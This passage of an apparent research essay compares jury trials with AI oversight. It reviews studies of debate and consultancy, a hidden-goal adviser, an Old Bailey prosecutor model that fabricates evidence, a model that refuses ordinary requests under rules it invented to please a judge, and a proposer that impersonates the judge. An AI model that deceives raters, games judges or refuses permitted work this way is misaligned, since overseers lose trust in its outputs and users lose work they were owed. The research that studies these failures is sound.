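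Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4 for consultancies, and they revealed less of the story (3.5% against 5.8%). The researchers suggest that a claim gains credibility when an opponent is present and doesn't refute it, whereas a lone consultant has to support everything with quotations.

The causes of wrong verdicts also differed between consultancies and debates. In 52% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the rater failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater used the available evidence poorly, as an underprepared defence lawyer might. Raters missed a clear argument from the honest debater in 38% of the wrong debate verdicts, and in 25% they stopped after a single round, before either debater could reply.

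When GPT-4 replaced the experts, having an opponent made no detectable difference. Raters were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was so bad at deceiving raters that they were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%), so an opponent had little deception to expose. A second advocate may therefore become more valuable as models get better at misleading people.

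The gap between 84% and 74% only just reached statistical significance. The researchers added consultancy partway through, so the two conditions didn't have quite the same participants. A bigger limitation is that the debaters knew more than the rater only because they had read a story the rater hadn't, and an honest debater could sometimes win by finding the right sentence.

### When the rater can see the evidence

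Two studies from 2024 tested how much debate helps a weaker AI judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues found that debates between AI models helped the judge answer questions about a story it could not read. According to Elasky and colleagues, the advantage shrank when the judge could read the story too. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues extended the tests to mathematics, code and logic in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. When nothing was hidden, Carro and colleagues report, debate did not consistently beat letting the AI judge answer alone. Some of the early success probably came from giving the judge evidence it lacked. Debate may help less with reasoning, which a rater who can read every line of a superhuman proof still needs help with.

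A May 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues tests this case more thoroughly. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and in each of five pairings the stronger model played both proposer and critic. They scored verdicts by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

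| Stronger model / AI judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) | Judge did its own checking, consultancy | Judge did its own checking, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
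| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The checking rates come from transcripts in which the judge reached the correct verdict. With a simpler prompt, the first pairing's gain fell to 7.3 points.

The critic helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what it said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's speech as if it were testimony. Five pairings are too few to fully separate these conditions from the models' general ability.

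Where the critic helped, it mostly stopped the judge from approving wrong answers, cutting the false positive rate by 7 to 10 points. Hearing more advocacy was not enough to produce this effect, since on the programming problems a judge with a second independent consultant still did worse than one who saw a debate. Rebuttals had no measurable effect either. In 94% to 99% of cases, a judge who saw only the answer and the critic's first assessment gave the same verdict as one who saw the whole debate.

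Jurors don't easily meet the second condition. The critic of a program can offer an input on which the program fails, and even a weak judge can work through that input. A rival pathologist can sometimes point to something similar, such as a fracture on an X-ray or a contradiction with the first expert's own report. But if the rival only offers a professional opinion that the bruise came from a fall, the jurors still have nothing they can check. A rater of superhuman outputs has the same problem whenever the critic's objection is as hard to follow as the answer.

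*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added mathematics problems in June and found a benefit in five of eight pairings. In one of those five, gpt-oss on mathematics scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when the judge saw only the answer. Debate only made up for the harm done by the lone advocate in consultancy. Gemini, by contrast, scored 0.906 with debate and 0.719 with the answer alone, so the critic did help there.

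The update also suggests that judges often copied the critic. For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it labelled correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that drop must come from question difficulty, since critics tend to fail on hard questions. Still, Elasky and colleagues think much of the benefit may come from the judge "rubber stamping" a better classifier. If so, the judge relies on the critic as a trusting juror relies on an expert, and its verdicts are only as reliable as the critic's.

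One commenter on the post objected that the setup was a grader with additional steps rather than adversarial debate. The critic was free to agree with the proposer, which opposing counsel in a trial normally can't do. The researchers accepted that their debates were not adversarial. Their results are good evidence for getting a second opinion, but weaker evidence for the courtroom's method of assigning someone to disagree.

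### Raters who start out wrong

Michael and colleagues' raters had no opinion about the stories beforehand, but jurors and people who rate AI outputs often do have prior opinions, some of them false. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn that such biases can lead to systematic errors when people check the work of more capable models.

A second advocate seems to help the judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy, with a single advocate, barely changed it (61.4% before and 60.0% after). Consultancy also tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

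Carro and colleagues ran a harder version in 2026, with topics in science and technology that few people know well. About half the participants began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and consultancy again made no significant difference (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Guessing would have given 50%, so participants were still not very reliable after debate.

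The AI judges in the same study are hard to compare with the people, because most of them could already answer many of the questions correctly before the debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not statistically significant, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also instructed judges to hold true or false beliefs, which brought their starting accuracy close to 50%. Two of the five commercial models then gained significantly from debate, by about 10 and 7 points, and the other three barely changed. People gained more than any of these, but every commercial model without such instructions was still more accurate after debate than the people.

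### A warning from a third party

The second AI doesn't have to argue for the other side. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to make four decisions with help from an AI adviser: whom to hire, which files to let a coding agent see, which business strategy to present to a board, and which fund to invest in. In two of the four conversations, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as steering an investor towards a fund with a high broker's fee. It achieved this goal in 65.4% of those conversations.

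Some participants also had a warden, a second model that read the conversation and sent them private advice when it detected possible manipulation. The warden couldn't block or edit messages. With a warden, the adviser's success rate fell to 30.4%.

The warden was a weaker model than the adviser. In simulations with AI models in the participants' place, the adviser succeeded 34.7% of the time with no warden, 13.5% with a warden about as capable as the model it protected, and 10.8% with one as capable as the adviser. This seems to conflict with Elasky and colleagues' finding that a critic has to be better than the judge, but the difference may lie in the task. A critic has to know whether the answer is right, while a warden only has to notice that the adviser is pushing. The participants could then look again at the candidates' profiles or the funds' odds. If a rater can't check an output,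 a warden's alarm gives them a reason for distrust but no better answer.

The warden also reduced the honest adviser's success rate by 8.6 points. In the hiring task, it often mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. The adviser never saw the warden's warnings, so it couldn't answer them. A court wouldn't let anyone advise jurors privately like this, partly because that person would be persuading them unopposed, as the warden does.

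### Experts who also argue better

A pathologist knows much more than jurors about causes of death. But jurors are probably about as good as the pathologist at many other things that matter in a trial, such as following an argument, noticing a dodged question and guessing why someone might lie. These skills can make up for some of what they don't know. Lawyers usually argue better than jurors, but most know far less pathology than the pathologist. In court, the best-informed person and the best arguer are usually different people, whereas a superhuman system could be both.

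GPT-4 did not argue well in 2023. Michael and colleagues' raters gave it 1.6 on a five-point scale for how well it engaged with its opponents' arguments, and gave human debaters 2.5. Models have improved since then. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered a language model in Oxford-style debates against human experts and found that it argued well, even over several turns.

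Engels and colleagues tried to measure what happens as the gap in ability grows. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a system trying to defeat it, and rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. The overseer's chance of winning is:

P(overseer wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((system's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

If the system is 400 points ahead at the game itself, the overseer wins one time in 11. But a 400-point lead in general ability may mean a larger or smaller lead at a particular game, so the researchers measured both.

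Debate did comparatively well. On the TruthfulQA question set, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning as debaters. The researchers expected this, because when both debaters improve, their gains cancel out. This is an advantage of having two sides, since a lone persuader has no opponent to offset its gains. On another question set, BoolQ, performance was mostly flat for both judges and debaters.

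They then considered a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. The chain works only if every step does, so if there were three steps and each succeeded 80% of the time, the whole chain would succeed only about 51% of the time. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the researchers estimated a success rate of 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games they tried. All these rates fell when the system to be overseen was stronger.

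These estimates extrapolate from models available in early 2025. They also assume that the debaters really oppose each other, but Engels and colleagues warn that advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge.

### One bad step in a hundred

An honest opponent may know an argument is wrong without being able to show where. Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem in 2020, when people debated simple but counterintuitive physics questions. As Michael and colleagues describe it, the dishonest debater could build a long argument from many pieces. Both debaters knew it was wrong, but neither could say with confidence which piece contained the mistake. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments.

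Suppose an AI system argues in 100 steps that a dam is safe. Each step is an estimate of a flow, a load or the strength of some soil. Only one step is wrong, but neither the system nor its opponent can tell which. The opponent has learned from thousands of similar dams that this one is unsafe, but it can't explain why in a way the rater could follow. It tells the rater that there is a mistake. The rater asks where, and the opponent guesses step 37. There is a 99% chance that step 37 is fine, in which case the opponent appears to be objecting only to avoid losing.

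Now suppose the dam is safe and all 100 steps are sound. A dishonest opponent can still insist there is a mistake somewhere and suggest step 37, and the rater sees a nearly identical debate.

Checking a few steps doesn't help much. Say the rater starts out thinking that the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one flaw, then checks *k* steps at random and finds nothing wrong. A sound argument always passes this test, and a flawed one passes with probability 1 − *k*/100. By Bayes' rule:

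P(argument is sound) = 1 ÷ (2 − *k*/100)

After 10 checks the probability is only 53%, and after 50 it is 67%. To reach 90%, the rater has to check 89 of the 100 steps, which is most of the work the debate was supposed to save.

A court would fall back on the burden of proof. Michael and colleagues suggest that raters in a debate could similarly report low confidence, or decide only when one side has positively proved its case. This would stop the rater from approving the unsafe dam, but also from approving the safe one. It would also lose some of the efficiency debate had in their experiment, where raters could treat a claim as more credible because nobody had refuted it.

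Jurors may hear fewer arguments like this, because a lawyer has to keep the case short enough for them to follow. If a pathologist took 100 steps to explain a bruise, jurors would probably stop following long before the faulty step. A superhuman system's argument may be long for legitimate reasons, so a rater can't treat length itself as suspicious.

It isn't clear how often obfuscated arguments would be a problem in practice. Michael and colleagues didn't find them to be a significant problem in their debates, where raters could rely on quotations from the story. Barnes and Christiano had picked tricky questions to find debate's limits. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study the limits of debates in ordinary prose in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. Buhl and colleagues list a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate still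 needs before it can support a case that an AI system is safe.

One proposed solution, prover-estimator debate, changes the rules. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), it ensures that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as a dishonest opponent, but only if certain assumptions about the argument's stability hold.

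## Ratings that train the persuader

A verdict barely changes how a pathologist testifies the next month, but a rating changes the model that produced the output. If a rater accepts a wrong output as right, training reinforces the features that fooled the rater. The rater then sees more outputs with those features and accepts more of them, which reinforces the features further.

Ratings train the persuader, and of all the differences between trials and ratings, this has the weakest counterpart in court. It also changes how reliable the listener must be. A juror who gets one case in a thousand wrong is excellent, but a rater with the same error rate may not be good enough, because training can find the output the rater misjudges and make it the model's usual answer. How much this matters depends on the optimisation pressure, meaning how much the persuader has been selected or trained to win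 approval.

### The best of a hundred answers

The simplest kind of optimisation pressure involves no training at all. A model writes 100 answers to a question, a rater scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose each score has two parts:

rating = quality + persuasive error

Persuasive error is the amount the rater mistakenly adds to or subtracts from the rating, for example by giving credit for a confident tone. Suppose too that quality and error are independent, and that each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1.

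The variances of independent quantities add up, so the ratings have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average. The winning answer's expected rating is therefore:

1.41 × 2.51 ≈ 3.5

Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that. The same arithmetic works for other numbers of answers (figures rounded):

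| Answers to choose from | Winner's average rating | Winner's quality | Winner's persuasive error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The rater in this example has no bias, so the errors average zero over all the answers. But the developer keeps only the answer with the highest rating, which the rater has probably overrated.

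This result still largely supports the jury argument, which requires only that the preferred outputs be better than the rejected ones. A perfect rater would have picked an answer with a quality of 2.5, so this rater gets about 70% of the possible improvement. If a worse rater's errors vary three times as much as quality does, which is plausible when the rater can't check the answers, quality makes up only a tenth of the winning rating. The best of 100 answers then has a rating of 7.9 and a quality of 0.8. Quality still rises with the number of answers, but slowly.

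### When harder selection makes answers worse

That result depends on the bell curve, which makes huge errors extremely rare. Suppose instead that a rater measures quality perfectly, except that one answer in 1,000 happens to contain a fake citation that fools the rater and adds 10 points to the rating.

| Answers to choose from | Winner's quality, perfect rater | Winner's quality, rater with the weakness |
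|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.5 |

With 10 answers, the fake citation almost never turns up. With 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one answer has it, and the rater will pick that answer however bad it is. So a rater who is right about 99.9% of answers chooses worse from 1,000 than from 100. With 10,000 answers, about ten have the fake citation and the rater picks the best of those, so quality recovers slightly.

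It recovers only because this rater has a single weakness worth a fixed number of points. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a more general result about heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve. They assumed that quality and error are independent and considered only outputs rated above some threshold. If the errors are heavy-tailed and quality is sufficiently less so, then as the threshold rises, the average quality of those outputs falls back to the average of all outputs. A very high rating is then evidence only that the rater has made a very large mistake. If the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising with the threshold. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier post on the same result, concludes that one can optimise at full speed in the light-tailed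 case but shouldn't optimise too hard in the heavy-tailed one.

Developers have a standard safeguard. During training they penalise the model for drifting from its original behaviour, and they measure the drift with a quantity called KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues show that heavy-tailed errors can defeat this too. If the original model produces some trick with probability *q*, and the trained model produces it with a small but much larger probability *α*, the drift is roughly:

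drift ≈ *α* × ln(*α* ÷ *q*)

Suppose a trick appears once in a million outputs, and training raises that to once in a thousand. The drift is tiny, about 0.007. But if the trick adds 10,000 points to an output's rating, the average rating rises by 10, even though 999 in 1,000 outputs are no better.

Some evidence suggests that real reward models are not this bad. Kwa and colleagues examined two, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text that one of the models would overrate. A model that used the best string they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points on average, with a drift of more than 13. But light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors without proving them, and the researchers expect that quality and error are not independent in practice.

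One way for independence to fail is that a model has to choose between them. Suppose it has ten minutes of computing time per answer and divides them between checking the answer and making it look convincing. Checking for *m* minutes produces a quality of √*m*, and spending the rest on presentation adds 2√(10 − *m*) to the rating. A model that only checks has a quality and a rating of 3.2. But the rating is highest when the model checks for two minutes and works on presentation for eight, which gives:

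rating = √2 + 2√8 ≈ 7.1

Quality has fallen to 1.4. Training on this rating would more than double the score and cut quality by more than half, even without a rare trick or error. A law firm faces a similar choice when it divides a client's money between rehearsing witnesses and investigating.

### What lawyers and experts learn from verdicts

Courts do put some optimisation pressure on persuaders. *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, a 1974 essay by the legal scholar Marc Galanter, distinguishes people who go to court once, such as an injured driver, from "repeat players" such as insurers and prosecutors, who handle many similar cases. Repeat players learn from each case and prepare for the next. They can also settle cases that might set a bad precedent for them and fight those that might set a good one, so over the years the rules move in their favour.

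Lawyers with enough money can test their arguments before trial. They can hire jury consultants, who survey local opinion and try out arguments on focus groups. They can also hold a mock trial, in which paid participants hear a short version of the case and explain how they judged it. The lawyers then rewrite the weak parts.

Hiring also puts pressure on experts to be persuasive. If a lawyer interviews ten pathologists and chooses the one most likely to impress a jury, half of that expert's apparent advantage would be persuasive error, as in the bell-curve example. Experts who do badly with juries are presumably hired less often, so over a career, verdicts influence who testifies and how.

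A model in training learns from far more ratings than a lawyer does from verdicts. A lawyer who tried one case a week for 30 years would see about 1,560 verdicts, and hardly any lawyer tries that many. A training run in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) took up to 1,200 steps with a batch size of 1,024, which means at least 1.2 million rated outputs, or eight times as many if the batch size counts prompts. The run lasted about 120 hours, so on average it passed the lawyer's career total in less than ten minutes. A trick that appears in one output in 1,000 would turn up about once in every batch.

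A verdict is also hard to learn from because it sums up days of evidence in one or two words, and jurors don't usually explain it. If a prosecutor wins, the reason may have been the pathologist's testimony, the closing speech or the defendant's guilt. In Liu and colleagues' main experiments, the model wrote eight answers to each prompt, an AI judge scored each one from 0 to 9, and the algorithm compared each score with the average of the eight. To learn this precisely, a lawyer would have to try the same case eight times before the same jurors, who would have to forget each trial before the next. Mock trials come closest, but each one costs money, and the participants won't decide the real case.

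Jurors also change from trial to trial. If a lawyer learns that one juror trusts anyone with a Scottish accent, that knowledge is useless at the next month's trial, so lawyers mainly benefit from weaknesses that most people share. A model in training is often rated by a judge that stays the same throughout, so it can keep earning higher ratings by exploiting any quirk of that judge, however peculiar. Developers could average over several raters to dilute the quirks, or train an opponent to expose them, as opposing lawyers with their own consultants sometimes can.

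It is hard to say how far the reliability of courts depends on this slow learning, because no court has dealt with persuaders who learn quickly. That uncertainty is a problem for the jury argument. Juries built their record, good or bad, against persuaders under weak optimisation pressure, so it may be poor evidence of how listeners do under strong pressure.

### A disputed experiment with human raters

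Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made the best-known attempt to measure this with human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models on two tasks and asked people to judge outputs from before and after the training. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters had the passage and three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In the programming task, raters had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

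During training, the researchers used substitutes for human raters. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming task, they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests available, because raters in a pilot study had relied on a couple of simple tests per program.

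After training, people approved more outputs, by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The false positive rate, here the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted as right, rose in all three set-ups:

| Task and source of the training score | Before training | After training | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
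| Reading, general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

(The paper's abstract gives the first and last rises as percentages. They are percentage points, and the relative increases are both about 60%.)

The raters put in no less effort, spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540). But the trained model's programs were tangled and hard to read, so the raters relied on tests. Its wrong programs often passed every test the raters wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on whether the output was actually correct, the models became more accurate and misled people much less. This suggests that the problem came from errors in the training score rather than from training itself.

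Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) wanted to build on this work but found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They agree that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in deployed systems trained on users' feedback (a well-known case is the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025). Their doubts are about the reading experiment.

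During training, the software had cut the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), to fewer than 500 each. In a check with GPT-4o, between 86% and 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the model usually couldn't find the right answer. The reward model didn't see the passage at all, so it couldn't have recognised the right answer and had little to reward except sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

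They then fixed one of the three set-ups, the reading task with general chat preferences. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the original effect of the reward model's scores rising while accuracy slipped.

Chandna and colleagues blame the missing text for all of the reward hacking, but one of their tests doesn't quite support this. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the scores rose, so the newer model or the new prompts must explain part of the difference. They also didn't repeat the study with human raters. Wen and colleagues' main finding was that models became more convincing when they were wrong, which can happen without them being wrong more often.

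The original researchers' reply appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the reanalysis. They say that popular training software often shortens texts, and that companies without the largest computing budgets may have the same problem. They intentionally withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check every answer against a long document. They also call the work a "model organism", a deliberately simplified case for studying a problem. A commenter objected that the original paper had presented its methods as standard practice, and that other researchers had cited it as a natural example of misalignment. The objection seems fair, since the paper does describe its method as standard.

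The programming result has held up better. The software shortened about a third of the task descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that experiment, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

Neither team tested the case most relevant to superhuman outputs, in which the system knows the answer but the rater can't check it. In the original reading experiment, the model and the reward model both usually lacked the information they needed, and after the repair they both had it. The repaired experiment suggests that a model will often learn to be right if that is the easiest way to score well. We don't yet know whether being right is still the easiest way when the rater can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

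### A prosecutor trained on an AI juror's verdicts

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained a persuader directly on a juror's reactions. They used records of 1,221 cases from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small language model played the prosecutor, with no defence to oppose it, and had a list of the evidence. A larger model played the juror and couldn't see the list.

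The prosecutor argued for three rounds, and after each one the juror gave a probability that the defendant was guilty. A neutral juror started at 50% and a stubborn one at 10%. The prosecutor's reward was the change in this probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The reward did not depend on whether the defendant was really guilty.

The researchers told the prosecutor to be honest. They told the juror that the prosecutor might withhold evidence, but that any evidence it revealed was true. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor also had to report truthfully, but nothing enforced that rule in the researchers' setup.

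Over 100 training steps, the smaller prosecutor's average shift in the stubborn juror's belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86, and the larger one's from 0.37 to 0.86. The juror therefore ended up about 96% sure of guilt on average, over 100 cases that the prosecutor had not trained on. Since the juror was nearly certain in nearly every case, it could hardly have been telling strong cases from weak ones.

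Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag, the trained prosecutor cited a handwritten note and a surveillance video from a pub. Neither was in the evidence, and all the trials took place in 1913 or earlier, before surveillance video existed. The prosecutor also misdescribed real evidence and told the juror what to believe, for instance that the probability of guilt was now over 90%. This behavior carried over to tasks outside the training, such as persuading a buyer to view a house or a patient to follow nutrition advice, where the larger model's fabrications more than doubled.

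By the end of training, the smaller prosecutor was inventing evidence in 73% of cases when facing the neutral juror and in nearly all cases when facing the stubborn one. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a higher standard of proof protected defendants because the prosecutor could only select from true facts. If a persuader can invent evidence and the listener can't check it, a higher standard may just give the persuader more reason to invent it.

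Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 arguments to measure how strongly each of 42 persuasion strategies was associated with a change in the juror's belief, after controlling for the case and the experimental set-up. Misrepresentation, false information and telling the juror what to believe were among the most effective strategies. Honest methods such as logical appeals also did well, and the reward didn't distinguish them from the others.

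Some of the fabrications may not have been lies. The researchers took false claims from the prosecutor's arguments and asked the model whether each was true. As training progressed, the model accepted more of any given set of false claims as true. It also made more of these mistakes when asked mid-trial than when asked outside the trial. This would weaken a duty of candour like the one lawyers owe in one-sided hearings, because a persuader can't disclose a falsehood that it doesn't recognise.

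Wei and colleagues tried several remedies:

- They listed the forbidden strategies in the prosecutor's instructions. This helped a little at first, but the model soon returned to those strategies during training, even when its written reasoning showed that it had registered the ban.
- They first trained the prosecutor on 614 examples of clean arguments. This cut the number of forbidden strategies by between 16% and 45% before the main training began, but much of the benefit then wore off.
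- They trained the model to recognise fabricated evidence. It became almost perfect at this and went on using forbidden strategies about as often as before.
- They subtracted points from the reward for each forbidden strategy. This cut their use by more than half, though it worked better against pressure on the juror than against distortion of the facts. The prosecutor also became much less persuasive than one trained without the penalty.

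The best compromise combined the penalty with the list of rules and clean examples from a stronger model. It reduced forbidden strategies by 72% for the smaller prosecutor and 61% for the larger one, and both still became more persuasive than at the start.

The penalty worked because an AI auditor could catch the prosecutor's fabrications by comparing each argument with the full list of evidence, which the juror never saw. A superhuman output may have no such list, and an auditor that knew no more than the rater would miss the same fabrications. The auditor was also a frozen model, so a prosecutor trained for longer might have learned to get fabrications past it. In a check of 30 cases, some of them from penalised models, human reviewers agreed with the auditor on 95% of its decisions.

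The experiment has other limits. The prosecutors were small models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, although one with 14 billion behaved similarly. The juror was also a model, and a person might have dismissed the surveillance video. The juror was told to trust the evidence, which made fabrication unusually easy. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what a persuader learns when nobody can contradict it than about how often it would fool people.

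### A weak model that deceived stronger judges

Liu and colleagues found that a rater more capable than the model it rates is not necessarily safe. In the jury argument, the listener's ignorance is the main danger, which suggests that such a rater should be safe. They treated gpt-oss-120b, a fairly strong model, as the reference judge whose opinion counted as correct. They trained smaller AI judges to imitate it, then used those judges to train other small models to follow instructions. Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned in writing first.

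Training with the judges that didn't reason led to ordinary reward hacking. Most of the models eventually got the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them, but the reference judge's scores for the same outputs rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed this but didn't prevent it. Neither a penalty for drifting from the original model nor rubrics written by the reference judge solved the problem.

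The reasoning judges seemed to solve the problem. Models trained with them also scored increasingly well with the reference judge. Progress was slow for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then suddenly sped up. When the researchers read the most successful model's outputs, they found that it had learned to score well by refusing ordinary requests under rules it had made up and adding a note praising its own refusal. It did this consistently in the more than 100 examples they inspected.

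The model, Llama-3.1-8B, was much weaker than the reference judge it deceived. It also did well on a public benchmark judged by a different model, GPT-4.1. In creative writing, GPT-4.1 preferred its outputs to those of a standard comparison model about 90% of the time, which ranked it above several far more capable systems. The researchers rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to warn it about the trick, but the trick still worked.

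Testing the judges on ordinary outputs would not have predicted these results. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the reference judge, the largest judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and the smaller of the two main reasoning judges scored 85.9. Training against the first led to obvious reward hacking, while training against the second led to a trick that the reference judge missed. Similarly, studies of how often jurors or raters are right about ordinary evidence are a poor guide to how accurately they would judge arguments that a persuader has refined through a million attempts.

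A second judge can still help if it has different weaknesses. The trick fooled the reference judge only when the training judge had learned to copy its reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that step, the resulting models fooled only the training judge, and the reference judge marked them down. They also suggest updating judges during training, for example by training them on the tricks that models discover.

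That requires someone to discover the tricks. In this case it was easy, because anyone who asks for an essay and gets a refusal can see something has gone wrong. Reading the outputs would help much less if they were superhuman proofs or contracts several thousand pages long.

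## Training two advocates against each other, and the rules they need

If people can't find the tricks a model has learned, a second model might. A critic trained alongside the proposer gains reward, at the proposer's expense, for each trick it exposes. This is a harder test than the debates described earlier, in which nobody trained the debaters on the verdict. But because the critic is rewarded for winning, training can also teach it tricks of its own.

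A small example shows what the critic is meant to change. Suppose a model could give either of two answers to a maths problem, and an AI judge scores each answer with its probability of being correct:

| | Score with no critic | Score after the strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, confidently presented | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Right answer, plainly presented | 0.7 | 0.6 |

With no critic, training favours the wrong answer. With a critic that always finds the strongest objection, an answer is worth only what survives it:

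value of an answer = the lowest score to which any critique can reduce it

Training then favours the right answer, 0.6 against 0.3. This depends on right answers withstanding criticism better than wrong ones. If the critic can persuade the judge to reject either just as easily, the criticism adds nothing.

### A lone proposer that impersonated the judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran this experiment at Google DeepMind. They used maths problems of the kind set in competitions. They knew the answers but kept them out of the debate training, so that they could measure afterwards how often the judge had been fooled. Each round went like this:

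1. The proposer reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private and writes a critique.
3. The AI judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The proposer's reward is the share of the eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six verdicts favour the proposer, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

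One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both roles and learned from both. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. On its own, the judge could solve about 67% of the held-out test problems. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the judge was weaker than the model it rated, but not by much.

The researchers compared this game with two others. In one, a proposer faced the same judge without a critic. In the other, software checked each answer against the known correct one, which should be about the best any judge could do.

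| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-back problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.6% | Fell |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% | Held |
| Known answers | 77.3% | Levelled off |

The lone proposer learned to write passages in which it posed as the judge, or as a critic who had already approved the solution. About 90% of its outputs did this when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. It also declared problems flawed and used authoritative language. Over time, the judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. A lawyer who ended a closing speech by reading out the jury's verdict would not fool the jurors, because they can see who is talking. An AI judge sees one stream of text and has to infer from it who wrote each part.

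The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the lone proposer and known answers, but that is only two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues care more about what happened after accuracy peaked. A developer who knows the answers can stop training at the peak and lose little by having no critic. But on the tasks for which anyone would want an AI judge, nobody knows the answers, so nobody can tell when accuracy peaks. The judge's scores can't be used to find the peak either, because the lone proposer's scores kept rising while its accuracy fell.

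The researchers also tried showing the judge two solutions side by side, with no critic, and the model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution. This supports the view that comparing solutions is a poor substitute for having a critic. When they told the proposer to give wrong answers, it still ended training solving problems about as well as if it had never received that instruction. However, following a prompt to give wrong answers is a mild form of dishonesty, and a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to correct.

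### What the critic learned

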